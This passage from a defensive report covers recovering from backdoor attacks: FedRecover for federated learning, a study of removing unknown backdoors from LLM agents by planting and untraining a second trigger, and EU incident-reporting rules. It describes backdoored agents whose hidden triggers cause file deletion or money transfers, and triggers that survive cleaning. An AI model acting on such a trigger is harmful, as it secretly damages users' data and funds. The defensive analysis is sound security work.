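In federated learning, the company cannot retrain centrally because the records stay on the gateways. It could exclude the captured gateways and repeat every round with the others, but this would use a lot of their computing power and bandwidth. Returning to an earlier model is also difficult because the company may not know in which round the attack began.

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces the work by having the service store every model and every client's changes during normal training. After the service detects the attackers, it starts again with a new model and estimates most of the changes that the honest clients would now send. It asks clients for real changes in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that and the last five, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Each client has to take part in about 220 of 2,000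 rounds, plus any rounds with extra requests.

In one test on images of handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and their backdoor worked 100% of the time. FedRecover cut this to 1%, and the recovered model misclassified 7% of ordinary images. Repeating all the training gave the same results, but FedRecover saved the clients an average of 88% of that work. The real changes were essential because a model rebuilt only from the stored history did little better than guessing.

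If 100 gateways each sent a 40 MB adapter change every day, ten weeks of changes would take up 280 GB, which would be affordable to store. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the service has to keep each gateway's individual changes. Secure aggregation hides these from the service, so a company that uses it cannot use FedRecover in this form.

#### The 115 decontamination runs

A company that downloads a poisoned base model may have no clean version to return to and no list of poisoned data. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that requires neither. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

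They tested this on language-model agents that use tools. The triggers were features such as a location or the language of the request, and the harmful actions included deleting files and transferring money. They had also trained the agents to write a set phrase on recognising a trigger, so they could measure recognition separately from the action.

The table shows what happened in 115 runs after the researchers planted the second backdoor, but before they trained the model to ignore it.

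| Result | Runs | Original harmful action | Recognition of the original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Gone | Mostly gone |
| Rerouted | 19 | Gone | Still present |
| Partly survived | 10 | Weakened | Varied |
| Persisted | 15 | Still active | Still present |
| Second backdoor did not take hold | 15 | Not classified | Not classified |

These figures are counts. The study's headline figure of about 56% leaves out the 15 runs in which the second backdoor did not take hold. The original backdoor was erased in 49% of all 115 runs.

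The original harmful action disappeared in 75 of the 100 remaining runs, but in 19 of those the model still recognised the trigger. In eight of the 19, that trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. The second backdoors in these tests also caused harmful actions, so a company that tries this defence should give the second backdoor a harmless action, such as writing a fixed word.

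The next step, training the model to behave well when the second trigger appeared, was much more effective. Huang and colleagues report 40 detailed runs. In 22, they trained the model to continue with the user's task, and the original harmful action fell below 5% in 21 of them. In the other 18, they trained it to name the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the original action fell below 5% in 14 of them.

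Even then, the model may recognise a trigger. The agents that learned to refuse no longer carried out the second backdoor's action, but they still recognised its trigger every time. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the internal layers of one cleaned model, although that model's answers were normal. It is unclear whether later training could reconnect such a trigger to a harmful action, so the company should repeat its tests after each update.

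Attackers can weaken the first step by planting several backdoors together. When tested against this, it erased only 28 of 78 backdoors (36%). However, when the researchers knew one trigger and trained the model to ignore it, 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models also fell below 5%. All these tests used one 8-billion-parameter model and one test environment, so the method is better as an extra precaution than as a substitute for a clean model.

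### Reporting to the authorities

In the European Union, a company that sells the gateways may have to report a poisoned update within a day under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), they also cover products that were already on the market. Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

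The manufacturer must report severe security incidents and any flaw in its product that attackers are actively exploiting. It sends one report through a shared platform, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The report goes to a national incident response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Report | Severe incident | Actively exploited flaw |
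|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within one month of the fuller notification | Within 14 days of a fix becoming available |

The text of the Act on EUR-Lex gives malicious code in a manufacturer's update channel as an example of a severe incident. It does not mention poisoned models, and whether altered weights count as code is debatable. But an incident is also severe if it can harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions. A backdoor that makes a security agent ignore attacks appears to meet that definition.

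In its early warning of an incident, the company must state whether it suspects a malicious act, but it does not have to prove one, since confirming a backdoor can take weeks. The company should decide in advance who can declare an incident, and record when that person learned of it. It must also tell affected users what happened and, where necessary, how they can protect themselves. Reporting an incident does not in itself increase the company's liability.

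#### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

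Many security agents will probably fall outside these rules. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, but under recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A gateway that only protects a water company's network would therefore not be high-risk on that ground.

The exception comes from a recital, which guides the interpretation of a law but is not binding, and it concerns only critical infrastructure. An agent that also stops machinery to protect workers has a purpose besides cybersecurity, so the exception may not apply to it. The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act do not depend on whether an AI system is high-risk.
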